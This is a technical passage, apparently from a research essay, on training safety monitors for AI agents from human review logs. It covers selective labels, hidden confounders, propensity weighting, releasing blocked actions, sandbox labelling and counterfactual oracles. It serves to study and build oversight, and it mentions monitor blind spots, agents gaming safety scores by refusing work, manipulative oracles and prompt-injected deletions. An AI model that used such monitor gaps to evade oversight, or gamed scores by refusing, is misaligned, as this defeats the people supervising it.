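Even without the first condition, the log limits what harm if run can be. In the delete example, 5.5 of the 100 commands ran and did harm, 49.5 ran and did none, and nobody knows about the other 45. If none of the 45 would have done harm, the rate is 5.5%. If all of them would have, it is 50.5%. In terms of the earlier formula,

(1 − b)·r ≤ harm if run ≤ (1 − b)·r + b.

These limits match two of the common treatments of blocked commands. Labeling them all safe gives 5.5%, and labeling them all harmful gives 50.5%. The log is consistent with every value in between, including the true value of 46%. The range is 45 points wide because reviewers blocked 45% of the commands, so more records from the same reviewers would not narrow it.

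A wide range can still be enough to decide whether to block a command. A company that blocks anything with more than a 5% chance of harm should block these commands, because even the lower limit exceeds 5%. With a threshold of 20%, the range is not enough to decide.

Logs from permissive reviewers give much narrower ranges. Claude Code's users approve well over 90% of permission prompts, so the range for all prompted actions together would be less than ten percentage points wide if someone found out what the approved actions did. The range could be far wider for a particular kind of command that users often block.

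The same reasoning applies when a developer tests a new monitor on an old log. As D'Amour explains, the uncertainty comes only from actions that the reviewers blocked and the new monitor would allow. If these make up 2% of all actions, the developer can use the log to calculate, to within two percentage points, the share of all actions that would be harmful and that the monitor would allow.

### Sensitivity analysis

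Treating every value in the range as equally plausible ignores what people know about the reviewers. A sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change a conclusion. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how much the outcome rate can differ between cases that look the same but received different decisions. For blocked and allowed actions, let δ be that difference, m − r. The earlier formula becomes

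harm if run = r + b·δ.

In the delete example, harm if run is 10% plus 0.45 times δ. If reviewers had no useful hidden information, δ would be zero and harm if run would be 10%. If blocked commands were 20 points more dangerous than allowed ones, it would be 19%. The true difference is 80 points, which gives 46%. Assuming only that blocked commands were at least as dangerous as allowed ones raises the lower limit from 5.5% to 10%.

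A developer can also start from a decision and find the δ that would change it. Harm if run passes the 20% threshold when δ reaches about 22 points, which means about 32% of the blocked commands would have done harm. Someone who knows the reviewers can judge whether that is likely. Rambachan and colleagues call such a value a "breakdown" level, and they used one to examine a credit score with data from an Australian bank. An analysis that ignored hidden confounding suggested that the score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes, and they calculated how much confounding would make the difference disappear.

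Other methods assume a limit on how much hidden information affects the decision, rather than the outcome. The textbook chapter *Selection on Unobservables* explains one that uses a multiplier, Γ. With Γ = 2, the odds of treatment (here, a block) can be up to twice as high for one of two cases that look the same. That is far too small for the delete example, where the odds of a block are 9 to 1 for production data and zero for test data, so no finite Γ is large enough. Even if reviewers also blocked a tenth of the test deletions, Γ would have to be 81. Rambachan and colleagues note that analysts may struggle to judge how hidden factors affected other people's past decisions.

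Information from outside the log can also narrow the range. Researchers sometimes use rejected loan applicants' defaults on other loans as a proxy outcome, and the result of running a blocked command in a sandbox could be used in the same way. Letting a random sample of blocked commands run would measure m directly, but it would cause some harm.

Bounds can sometimes show that a system needs replacing even when its exact accuracy is unknown. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) study algorithms that make decisions about two groups of people. They measure errors in each group and the difference in how often the groups receive a given decision. They then test whether the current algorithm would be among the best available compromises between these measures under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it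 would not, they construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. With overlap and no hidden confounder, they can determine the best compromises exactly. The October 2026 draft does not apply the method to real data, so it is unclear how often the test would reject a system in use.

### Several reviewers with similar caseloads

When reviewers differ, one may have allowed the kind of command that another would have blocked. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses such differences to narrow the worst-case range. The method requires that cases that look the same in the log are assigned to reviewers as if at random. The reviewers must also differ in what they allow, and who reviews a case must affect its outcome only through the decision.

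Suppose three reviewers each receive a random share of the delete commands. The careful one behaves like the reviewers in the original example. The lenient one blocks 20% of production deletions and no test deletions. The inattentive one can't tell production deletions from test deletions and blocks 40% of each.

| Reviewer | Blocked | Allowed and harmful | Range for harm if run |
|---|---|---|---|
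| Careful | 45% | 5.5% | 5.5% to 50.5% |
| Lenient | 10% | 37% | 37% to 47% |
| Inattentive | 40% | 27.6% | 27.6% to 67.6% |

Because the commands arrive at random, harm if run is the same for all three reviewers, so it must lie within all of their ranges. With only the careful and inattentive reviewers, the range would be 27.6% to 50.5%, about half as wide as the careful reviewer's alone. The lower limit comes from the inattentive reviewer, who lets more harm through, and the upper limit comes from the careful reviewer, who lets more harmless commands through. Adding the lenient reviewer narrows the range to between 37% and 47%.

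Chen and colleagues also give a formula for an exact answer. With two reviewers, it divides the difference in the harm they let through by the difference in the share of commands they allowed. For the lenient and careful reviewers this is 31.5/35, or 90%, nearly twice the true rate of 46%. The formula fails here because every extra command the lenient reviewer allowed was a production deletion. It would give the true rate if the lenient reviewer had instead allowed an extra 10% of both the production and the test deletions. Chen and colleagues consider the condition behind the formula too strong for many real cases, and recommend using the range when that condition doesn't hold.

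They tested both approaches on 10,459 home-loan applications with known repayment outcomes. They randomly assigned the applications to ten simulated loan officers and hid the outcomes of the loans these officers refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on a hidden variable related to repayment. As that variable's influence grew, the range-based method increased its advantage over training only on approved loans. It also beat the method based on the exact formula, even when the formula's condition held, perhaps because the ratio is hard to estimate. Reweighting approved loans by their recorded features made little difference. But a real lender had already approved all 10,459 applications, so the test does not cover people the lender turned down.

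Random assignment also allows an exact comparison of two groups of reviewers without knowing what any blocked command would have done. D'Amour explains this result, which Ben-Michael and colleagues derived for trials in which some decision-makers get help from an AI system. In the delete example, the careful reviewer let through 31.5 fewer harmful commands per 100 than the lenient one. Both received equally dangerous commands, so the careful reviewer blocked 31.5 more harmful ones. That reviewer blocked 35 more commands in total, so the other 3.5 were harmless.

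Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a method called contraction for comparing a model with human decision-makers. It starts with the cases that the most lenient person allowed and removes those that the model scores as riskiest until the share allowed matches a stricter person's. In the delete example, a monitor would have to remove 35 of the lenient reviewer's 90 allowed commands to match the careful reviewer. Since the commands look identical, its choice would be random, and about 22.6 of the remaining 55 would do harm, compared with 5.5 harmful commands that the careful reviewer allowed. Contraction would therefore show that the careful reviewer had information that the monitor lacked.

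Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, applied similar reasoning to 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Which judge a defendant saw depended largely on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If the judges differed only in how much risk they tolerated, the extra people strict judges jailed would have been the riskiest of those lenient judges released. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have made all their extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but made only a third from that group.

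Kleinberg and colleagues also estimated that an algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same recorded features, and checked whether the judges' unrecorded information could undermine the estimate. A model trained to imitate the judges made better release decisions than the judges did, which suggests that judges departed from their usual pattern mostly because of noise. If reviewers' unrecorded information were similar, it would do little damage to a monitor's training data. But it is probably more useful than the judges' was, because judges have to predict a stranger's behaviour, while a developer often knows for certain which database a command will reach.

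Few agent logs are likely to meet the condition on assignment. Most users review only their own agent, and someone who works on live systems sees different commands from someone who writes test scripts. Strict users may also change what the agent does after an approval, for example by giving it more detailed instructions. A shared approval queue would come closer to meeting the condition, especially if the software assigned each request to a reviewer at random. A company could also randomly assign sessions to a stricter or a more lenient version of a reviewing model.

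### Agreement among experts as a label

When every reviewer blocks a certain kind of action, there are no differences between reviewers to learn from, but their agreement might be informative. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova train a model to predict experts' decisions. If the model predicts less than a 5% chance that an expert would make the decision that reveals the outcome, they use the experts' decision as the label. Otherwise, they use the observed outcome. Applied to a review log, this method would label commands that almost nobody allows as harmful.

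They tried this on calls to the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County. It made no difference to overall accuracy, probably because the model could seldom predict with confidence that staff would decide against investigating. It helped in a version of the data with artificial outcomes, designed so that the staff's confident decisions not to investigate were correct.

Most logs contain only one decision per case, so apparent agreement may reflect one person's habits. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much each prediction would change if one expert's decisions were given more weight. It treats a prediction as reflecting expert agreement only if the prediction doesn't depend heavily on a few people.

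They tested the method in simulations with 20 experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority. A model trained only on whether patients were later admitted to hospital had an AUROC of 0.80 for identifying those who needed priority. Adding labels from expert agreement raised it to 0.86, even when the experts made frequent mistakes about patients on whom they disagreed. When all the experts denied priority to every woman, the AUROC fell to 0.60, because the method treated their shared bias as expert knowledge. These figures don't measure how well agreement replaces missing outcomes, because every admission outcome was available in the simulations and the improvement came from patients who needed priority but not admission.

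On 46,544 real hotline calls, the combined labels made the model better at identifying families who later received services, with little loss in predicting which children would leave home. But this test covered only calls that staff had investigated, so it could not show whether staff were right about the calls they consistently declined to investigate.

Agreement doesn't solve the problem of hidden confounders. In the delete example, reviewers blocked 45% of commands that looked identical, so the method would find no agreement and would keep using the misleading outcomes of the allowed ones. It is better suited to commands that many people independently refuse, which may be rare in logs where users approve nearly everything. Thousands of identical blocks from one reviewing model would count as only one expert's judgement.

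## Training objectives that target harm if run

A developer who wants a monitor to estimate harm if run can make better use of the outcomes of allowed actions, or can find out what blocked actions would have done. The first approach takes little effort, but its estimates are right only if the log contains everything relevant that the reviewers knew. The second relaxes that requirement, but it requires allowing real harm, building a faithful copy of the agent's environment, or spending many hours of expert time.

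### Outcomes of allowed actions only

The simplest objective leaves out every action on which a reviewer intervened. The monitor minimises

Σ (1 − d)·L(y, p),

where L is the usual penalty for giving the score p to an action with outcome y, and the factor (1 − d) removes the actions that didn't run as proposed. With enough data, the score approaches the rate of harm among allowed actions. In the invented log of 10,000 actions, where reviewers stopped 80% of risky actions, that rate is the correct 40%.

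The main cause of failure is a hidden confounder, such as the unrecorded database in the delete example, which led to an estimate of 10% instead of 46%. The objective can also fail when the log is complete but the monitor receives only part of it. Suppose the log records the database, but looking it up before every command takes too long, so the monitor has to score commands without it. A monitor trained on allowed commands would still learn 10%, because most of the production deletions are missing from its training data.

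The mix of examples can cause a milder problem. Risky actions make up 10% of proposals in the invented log but only 2% of allowed actions. A small model that can't fit both risky and routine actions well would mostly fit the routine ones.

### Propensity weighting

Weighting corrects the mix. The developer first trains a model on all the records, allowed and blocked, to estimate each action's propensity g(x, a), the probability that an action with those recorded features runs. Each allowed action then counts 1/g times in training:

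Σ (1 − d)/g(x, a) · L(y, p).

An allowed action with a propensity of 0.2 gets a weight of 5 because it represents itself and four similar actions that reviewers stopped. In the invented log, 200 risky actions ran and 80 of them did harm. With the weight, they count as 400 harms among 1,000 actions, which recovers the 40% harm rate. Weighting also corrects the overall harm rate from 1.9%, the rate among allowed actions, to 4.9%, the rate if every action had run.

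Weighting also solves the slow database look-up problem. Reviewers allowed 10% of the production deletions and all the test deletions, so each production deletion that ran gets a weight of 10. The 4.5 harmful ones count as 45, and the one harmful test deletion brings the total to 46 per 100 commands. The monitor learns the correct average without access to the database. This is useful in practice because developers sometimes withhold information from a monitor, as Anthropic does with tool outputs.

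Weighting matters much less if the monitor's inputs already include everything that affects the propensity. Coston and colleagues reweighted their child-welfare data so that the calls staff had not investigated resembled all calls, and saw no improvement. They think this was because they had plenty of data and a flexible model.

Large weights make the estimate unstable. The 40% in the invented log comes from 200 risky actions, so its standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. If reviewers stop 99% of risky actions, only ten run, each with a weight of 100. The estimate is still 40% on average, but its standard error grows to about 15 points, and one harm more than the expected four would raise it to 50%. Reducing the standard error to 3.5 points again would require a log 20 times as long. A common remedy is to cap the weights. A cap of 20 would make the estimate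 of the overall rate steadier but lower it from 4.9% to about 1.8%, because the risky actions no longer count in full.

Weighting still requires overlap, because an action that reviewers never allow has a propensity of zero, and it can't correct for hidden confounders.

### Doubly robust estimation

Weighting depends on the propensity model, while training on allowed actions depends on the outcome model. Doubly robust estimation combines them and needs only one of the two to be right. Let ĥ(x, a) be an outcome model's estimate of harm if run. For each action, allowed or blocked, the developer calculates

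ĥ(x, a) + (1 − d)/g(x, a) · (y − ĥ(x, a))

and then takes the average. For a blocked action the second term is zero, so only the model's prediction counts. For an allowed action, the second term compares the prediction with what happened and multiplies the error by the action's weight. The errors on allowed actions therefore also correct the predictions for similar actions that never ran.

Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts a 20% harm rate for the risky actions in the invented log. That would mean 40 harms among the 200 that ran, but there were 80. With a weight of 5, the 40 extra harms add 200 per 1,000 actions, which raises the estimate from 20% to 40%. The table shows what happens when the propensity model is wrong, either alone or together with the outcome model. The weighting column divides the weighted harms by the 1,000 risky actions proposed.

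| | Outcome model alone | Weighting alone | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Outcome model predicts 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Propensity model gives 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Both wrong | 20% | 20% | 30% |

A developer can also use the calculated values as training targets, although individual values can fall outside the range 0 to 1. If both models are right, a risky action that ran and did harm gets a target of 3.4, one that ran safely gets −1.6, and a blocked one gets 0.4. Over many such actions the targets average 0.4. A penalty that only works with labels between 0 and 1 can't be used with these targets, so the developer would have to minimise squared error instead.

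Using two models doesn't protect a doubly robust estimate from a hidden confounder, because both models learn from the same records. If the log omits the database in the delete example, the outcome model predicts a 10% chance of harm. This exactly matches the harm rate among the allowed commands, so the doubly robust estimate is also 10%.

### Precision and recall for harm if run

Coston and colleagues use doubly robust estimation to evaluate models. Their definitions replace the recorded outcome with the outcome if nobody had intervened. In the notation used here, with "flagged" meaning that the score exceeds the threshold:

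- Recall is P(flagged | Y(0) = 1), the share of actions harmful if run that the monitor flags.
- Precision is P(Y(0) = 1 | flagged), the share of flagged actions that would do harm.
- A monitor is calibrated if, among actions with scores between r₁ and r₂, the share that would do harm is close to the middle of that range.

A monitor that flags every risky action in the invented log and nothing else gets quite different scores depending on which records the developer uses to evaluate it.

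| Evaluated on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes of all actions | 8% | 48% |
| Allowed actions only | 40% | 48% |
| Allowed actions, weighted by propensity | 40% | 82% |
| Truth | 40% | 82% |

If a monitor is scored against recorded outcomes, each prevented harm that it flags counts as a false alarm. Scoring it only on allowed actions fixes the precision but not the recall, because those actions exclude most of the harms the monitor would have caught.

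Coston and colleagues tested these evaluations on 100,000 artificial cases for which they knew both outcomes. Without treatment, 40% of the cases would have ended badly. Treatment cut the risk to a tenth of its untreated level, and simulated decision-makers treated 55% of the cases, so only 17% had a recorded bad outcome. The counterfactual model was better than the observational one, but evaluation on recorded outcomes ranked them the other way round. Evaluating only on untreated cases also gave inaccurate results, and the doubly robust evaluation came closest to the truth. The test was favourable because the models had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the data.

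On the child-welfare calls, the observational model did better when judged by recorded outcomes, the two models appeared to tie on calls without an investigation, and the counterfactual model did better in the doubly robust evaluation. Nobody knows which result is correct for real calls, and the doubly robust evaluation relies on the same assumption as the counterfactual model, that there are no hidden confounders. The social workers' later decisions are therefore a useful separate check. If each model selected half of the calls for investigation, as staff did, the counterfactual model would include 73% of those that later led to a child's placement outside the home, and the observational model would include just over half.

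Evaluating on recorded outcomes can also do damage when a developer acts on the results. In the artificial data, one group received treatment more often than the other, but both had a false-negative rate of 0.50 for the outcome without treatment (calculated from scores instead of yes-or-no decisions). Coston and colleagues then applied a standard fairness correction that equalised the groups' rates on recorded outcomes. The rates for the outcome without treatment rose to 0.58 for the group treated more often and 0.64 for the other. Similarly, a company that adjusted a monitor until two teams had equal recorded error rates could leave the less closely reviewed team with more missed dangers.

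### Releasing a random share of blocked actions

Stripe, which processes online payments, blocks payments that look fraudulent and so never learns whether they were. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018), a talk about Stripe's fraud detection, describes letting through a small random share of the payments the system would have blocked and recording what happens.

In Manapat's illustration, a model scores a million payments and blocks the 100,000 that score above 50, except for a random 5%. Of the 5,000 released, 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 20 high-scoring payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 were fraudulent. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50, so the model's recall is 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%. To train the next model, Stripe gives the released payments a weight of 20 and those that scored below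 50 a weight of 1.

This resembles propensity weighting, but the weight comes from a random draw made after the usual decision, so it doesn't depend on what the reviewers knew. For example, out of 10,000 of the delete commands with the database missing from the log, reviewers block 4,500, and the company releases 225 of those at random. About 202 of these do harm, and giving each a weight of 20 yields an estimate of about 4,050 harms. Adding the 550 harms among the commands that reviewers allowed gives 4,600 out of 10,000, the correct 46%, which none of the methods that reuse old outcomes can recover.

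The drawback is that some of the released actions do harm. In the invented log, reviewers stopped 980 actions. Releasing 5% of them means running 49, of which 40 are risky and about 16 would do harm. Estimating a 40% harm rate with a standard error of 5 points takes 96 released actions, about 38 of them harmful, whether the company runs ten thousand actions a month or ten million.

Stripe reduces the cost by varying the release rate. According to Manapat, it releases more of the payments just above the threshold, where the model is least certain, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 of those with the highest scores. A risk team might budget, say, $10,000 a month for the resulting fraud. But very low release rates create very large weights. When Stripe first tracked its precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures fluctuated because one released payment with a weight of 10,000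 could shift them when it entered or left the window.

Manapat also warns that the random draws must apply to independent events. A fraudster whose card fails will try it again, so Stripe has to release or block a whole payment session. Agents also retry blocked actions. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of release, an agent that tried 20 times would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A single draw would have to cover the rest of the session, which makes each release more dangerous.

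Releasing blocked actions is unacceptable when the possible harm is severe. A fraudulent payment has a known cost that a company can budget for, but nobody can undo the leak of a medical record or restore a database that has no backup. Suppose that the invented log covers a month and that one in 1,000 of the blocked risky actions would destroy a company's only copy of its customer data. If the company released 40 risky actions a month, it would have a 38% chance of losing the data within a year. The releases may also harm outsiders who never agreed to the experiment, and the company would have run the harmful action after its own reviewer had blocked it.

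*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) calculates how long a decision-maker should keep accepting cases to learn from them. In the model, all cases look alike, a rejected case reveals nothing, and an accepted one brings a gain or a loss. If later results count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first, becomes stricter as evidence accumulates, and may stop accepting cases permanently. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy never stops accepting cases. But a finite number of losses doesn't change an average over an infinite future, so this objective gives no weight to the harm done while learning. The first policy is a better guide for agents, and if one harm outweighs thousands of useful actions, it may accept no cases at all.

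A company could limit random release to actions with minor consequences, such as edits to files that have a backup. This measures harm if run for those actions only. Applying the result to serious actions assumes that reviewers are about as accurate on both kinds, which is doubtful if they check more carefully when a command could do serious damage. Someone also has to judge severity in advance, and may mistake a serious action for a minor one.

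### Running blocked actions in a sandbox

Developers can get the missing outcomes without real harm by running blocked actions in a sandbox. They restore the workspace to its state just before the reviewer's decision, run the action, and label it by its effects. The monitor then trains on real outcomes for allowed actions and sandbox outcomes for blocked ones. In the invented log, running all 980 blocked actions would reveal about 322 harms, which together with the 168 recorded harms gives the correct total of 490. This works even for kinds of actions that reviewers never allowed, and regardless of what reviewers knew when they decided. It requires a snapshot from the time of the decision, which ordinary logs don't include.

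The label's accuracy depends on how closely the copy matches the real environment, and even a perfect copy shows only the action's immediate effect unless the session continues. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence of this problem in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They checked each action an agent proposed by running it in a separate sandbox, and returned any blocked action to the agent for revision. On a benchmark of digital office tasks, the agent scored 84.7 out of 100 for keeping within its permissions, compared with 76.8 with no check, but it still committed violations later in its sessions. Using a language model's predictions instead of the sandbox worked just as well, with a score of 85.1.

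That experiment guided an agent instead of training a monitor, and the agent can raise its safety score by refusing to act. When Zhao and colleagues inverted the predictions, the safety score rose to 90.1 while task completion fell from 82.4 to 13.7. So the similar scores for the sandbox and the predictions don't show that the two were equally accurate, though they suggest that checking one action at a time misses some of the harm.

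To include delayed harm, a developer can let the session continue several times from the same point. *Predict, Don't React* does the equivalent for text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes sampling M continuations of an unfinished response, scoring each one for risk with an existing safety model, and training on the average:

v = (1/M)·Σ (risk of continuation m).

To label an agent's action, the developer would restore the snapshot, run the action, and let the agent continue without a reviewer. If four of ten continuations ended in harm, the label would be 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.15. The label depends on which agent continues the session, so labels from a clumsy agent may be too high for a careful one.

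Snapshots also make it possible to compare decisions. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, starts each branch from the same history and the same copy of the environment. It varies only the intervention, such as allowing the action, narrowing its scope, asking for approval or blocking it. Two such branches show both Y(0) and Y(1) for one case, apart from chance differences in how the agent continues.

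This matters most to a developer who wants to penalise counterfactual harm, the harm an action does compared with an alternative. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a decision-making system to maximise good outcomes minus a penalty for the share of individuals who do worse than they would have under a reference action. Since their data contain only one outcome per decision, they have to assume how strongly an individual's outcomes under the two actions correlate. They recommend trying a range of values, because they can't estimate the right one from the data. Estimating harm if run doesn't require this assumption, and a developer could measure the correlation with paired sandbox runs of the two actions.

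The nearest existing work trains monitors on logs of agents that researchers run in controlled environments. In *HazardAuditor*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran four agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and converted their logs into one format. They label a session unsafe if the agent attempts an unauthorised or harmful action, even if the attempt fails. Blocking an action therefore can't turn the label from unsafe to safe, which is an advantage over labels based on recorded harm. But the label is still a judgement of the agent's behaviour, so an authorised command with an unforeseen destructive effect might count as safe.

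The resulting monitor classified 86.5% to 95.5% of sessions correctly, depending on the agent. *BraveGuard* (2026) describes the best earlier monitor of this kind, which scored 71% to 91.5%. Most of the gain came from a training method that rewards correct verdicts directly, since ordinary training on Feng and colleagues' data gave 74% to 91%, about the same as the earlier monitor. *BraveGuard* also trains on complete sessions, including tool outputs and environment changes. A developer who wanted a score before an action runs would have to cut off each training example before the action runs.

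### Simulated tools and expert judgement

A language model can simulate a tool that is too dangerous or too expensive to copy. ToolEmu does this, and *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes it as a way to bring out risky actions without consequences. Simulated results can cover emails, payments and other actions that a sandbox handles badly. But the simulator can get the consequences wrong. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that an inaccurate prediction can make an unsafe action look acceptable, and that a system choosing among predicted outcomes tends to pick those the model predicts too favorably.

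Zhao and colleagues tested seven language models as predictors of risk. Some missed many of the risky actions but still had high overall accuracy, which is possible when most actions are safe. Several were noticeably worse at predicting risk more than one step ahead. A monitor trained on such predictions would inherit these gaps. *SafePred* (2026) reports that a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's predictions made an agent about as safe as a much larger model did, so the approach can run with less compute. But nothing in this kind of training could correct the larger model's mistakes.

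Human experts can also label whether an action would cause harm if it ran, rather than whether to approve it. A clumsy but harmless edit should therefore get a 0. The training objective is the same as for reviewers' decisions. Experts can take their time and look up facts that were not on the reviewer's screen.

Researchers disagree about whether these experts should see what happened next. In *CORA* (2026), a paper on agents that operate phones, annotators saw only the user's goal, the current screen and the proposed action, so that later events could not influence their labels. In *DreamGuard* (2026), annotators used the consequences. GPT-5.1 suggested which action in a session first created a concrete hazard, two people independently checked the suggestion, and the researchers excluded unclear cases from their tests of timing.

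For training, it seems better to let experts see an action's consequences when they label it. A monitor must not receive future events as inputs, but its labels should be as close to the truth as possible. An expert who sees no more than the monitor can't tell whether "make clean" will delete source code and has to guess. Blocked actions have no consequences, so the experts would need a sandbox result or would have to work as the *CORA* annotators did. Running a random sample of blocked actions in a sandbox would show how often the experts are wrong.

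### The counterfactual oracle

Research on oracles, advanced AI systems that only answer questions, has produced an objective much like random release, but for a different reason. If people act on an oracle's answers, the oracle can make a prediction come true by announcing it, or use its answers to manipulate them. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is scored only when nobody reads its answer.

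After the oracle answers, a random draw occasionally triggers an "erasure". The answer then stays hidden, an automated system waits for the true result, and the oracle receives a score. On every other occasion, people read the answer and the oracle gets nothing. Its reward is

R = I_E·S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a rule such as −(F − o)² that gives the best average score for an honest estimate. The oracle does best by reporting E(F | E), the expected value when nobody sees the answer. Manipulating readers gains it nothing, because it earns no reward when there are readers.

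Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased unread, but not when people read them. This was the intended result, because the network had learned to predict profits without its own influence. A prediction of 10.5 for the same company would have come true if people had read it (4.2 + 6.3), so a system rewarded for accuracy on predictions that people read could settle on that figure.

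If a monitor warns that an action is dangerous and a reviewer blocks the action, the harm doesn't occur and the warning looks wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want this kind of prediction, which prevents itself from coming true. Scoring the monitor on recorded outcomes would therefore penalise its most useful warnings. Developers can remove this penalty by scoring the monitor only when nobody sees its warning.

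Measuring harm if run requires running the action as well as hiding the score. If human reviewers still stopped 80% of risky actions without the monitor's help, the hidden scores would match recorded harm, and the monitor would learn 8%. Armstrong and O'Rourke make a similar point about medicine, where an oracle can predict whether a treatment works only if someone gives the treatment when the answer is hidden. They also advise against putting the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then predict a world that includes the second one's answer. Similarly, if a second safeguard might catch the released action, the monitor would predict harm with that safeguard in place. A counterfactual oracle for harm if run therefore requires random release with every other check switched off, and it causes at least as many harms as random release does.

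Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, translates the idea into ordinary machine learning. The system trains continuously on a random subset of the cases it meets, chosen after it has answered. Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes the same procedure. Because the system can't tell which cases will be used for training, it can't behave well only on those. This helps protect against a monitor that treats tests differently from real use, which fixed training sets don't do. Wei Dai lists remaining problems, such as a hostile party gaining control of the training signal, or training that produces a system with some aim other than accuracy.

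*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* replaces the original oracle's real erasures with erasures in the world model that the system uses for planning. No real warnings have to be hidden, but the design depends on the accuracy of that model. Using a simulator instead of random release involves the same tradeoff.

### What each objective needs

| Objective | Data needed | Main assumption | Typical failure |
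|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes of allowed actions | Outcomes of allowed actions | The monitor's inputs include everything relevant that reviewers knew | Scores too low for actions that reviewers blocked for unrecorded reasons |
| Propensity weighting | The same, plus features and decisions for all actions | The log includes everything relevant that reviewers knew, and every kind of action sometimes runs | A few actions with huge weights decide the result |
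| Doubly robust estimation | The same as for weighting | The same, and either the outcome model or the propensity model is right | A hidden confounder misleads both models |
| Random release | Outcomes of a random sample of blocked actions | Releases are truly random and independent | Real harm, or too few releases to learn from |
| Sandbox labels | A snapshot from before each decision | The copy behaves like the real environment | Misses delayed harm and effects on the outside world |
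| Simulator labels | A model that predicts consequences | The predictions are accurate for rare, harmful actions | Dangerous actions look safe |
| Expert judgement | Context, proposed actions and experts' time | Experts can foresee the consequences | Experts lack the same facts as the monitor |
| Counterfactual oracle | Outcomes from random occasions when nobody sees the score | No other safeguard intervenes on those occasions | Learns recorded harm if reviewers keep working |

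## Observing and intervening in language-model guardrails

The agent chose each action in a log before any reviewer saw it, and its choice may have depended on facts that the monitor never receives. If earlier agents chose a dangerous kind of action only when it was safe, a monitor could learn that this kind of action is safe, even if a developer recovered the outcome of every blocked action.

### The agent's choice as evidence

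Suppose an agent finds an old folder in 1,000 sessions that look the same to a monitor. The folder holds temporary files that can be deleted without harm in 500 sessions, and the only copy of someone's work in the other 500. The agent looks inside before deciding whether to delete it. It proposes deleting 450 of the disposable folders and, by mistake, 10 of the irreplaceable ones, and no reviewer intervenes.

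Of the 460 deletions in the log, 10 (2.2%) did harm. If the agent had deleted every folder, the harm rate would have been 50%. The folder's contents are a hidden confounder, like the unrecorded database in the delete example, but here they influence the agent's choice instead of the reviewer's. A monitor trained on this log would treat a proposed deletion as evidence that the folder is disposable.

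That inference is correct as long as the agent keeps looking inside folders. Only 2.2% of the deletions it proposes would do harm if run, and a monitor that assumed 50% would block hundreds of useful ones. The inference fails when the agent arrives at a proposal differently. If a new version of the agent skips the check and deletes every folder, half of its deletions will do harm. If a prompt injection directs the agent to delete irreplaceable folders, all of those deletions will do harm. Companies use monitors largely to catch cases like these.

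Developers can create this confounder on purpose by training a monitor without tool outputs, which auto mode also withholds from its classifier. The monitor would then have to infer the folder's contents from the agent's behaviour.

The training objectives described so far don't solve this problem. Random release and sandbox runs show what the agent's own blocked proposals would have done, so in this example they still give 2.2%. To learn the 50% figure, a developer needs a record of what the agent saw, or has to run deletions that the agent didn't propose.

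### Conditioning on an action and setting it

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the difference between observing and intervening with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns from records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but the records don't include what the expert knew.

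Let θ be the box with the prize, a the box someone opens, and o the result, which is +1 for the prize. When the model observes the expert opening box 1, it should conclude that the prize is there:

P(o = +1 | a) = Σ P(o = +1 | θ, a)·P(θ | a) = 1,

where the sum runs over both values of θ. Now suppose that somebody who knows nothing opens box 1. This choice says nothing about where the prize is, so each value of θ keeps its probability of 1/2. Causal inference marks an action set from outside in this way with the operator "do":

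P(o = +1 | do(a)) = Σ P(o = +1 | θ, a)·P(θ) = 1/2.

The two formulas differ only in the last factor, which is P(θ | a) when we condition on the action and P(θ) when we set it. P(θ | a) includes what the choice of action reveals about θ. In the folder example, the probability that the folder is irreplaceable is 10/460 if we condition on a proposed deletion and 1/2 if we set the proposed action to deletion.

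Ortega and colleagues mainly study models that choose actions themselves. A model that has learned from an expert might open a box at random and then be certain of finding the prize, because the expert always found it. They call this self-delusion and distinguish it from ordinary confounding in observed data. A monitor watches another system act, and conditioning on those actions works well if that system doesn't change.

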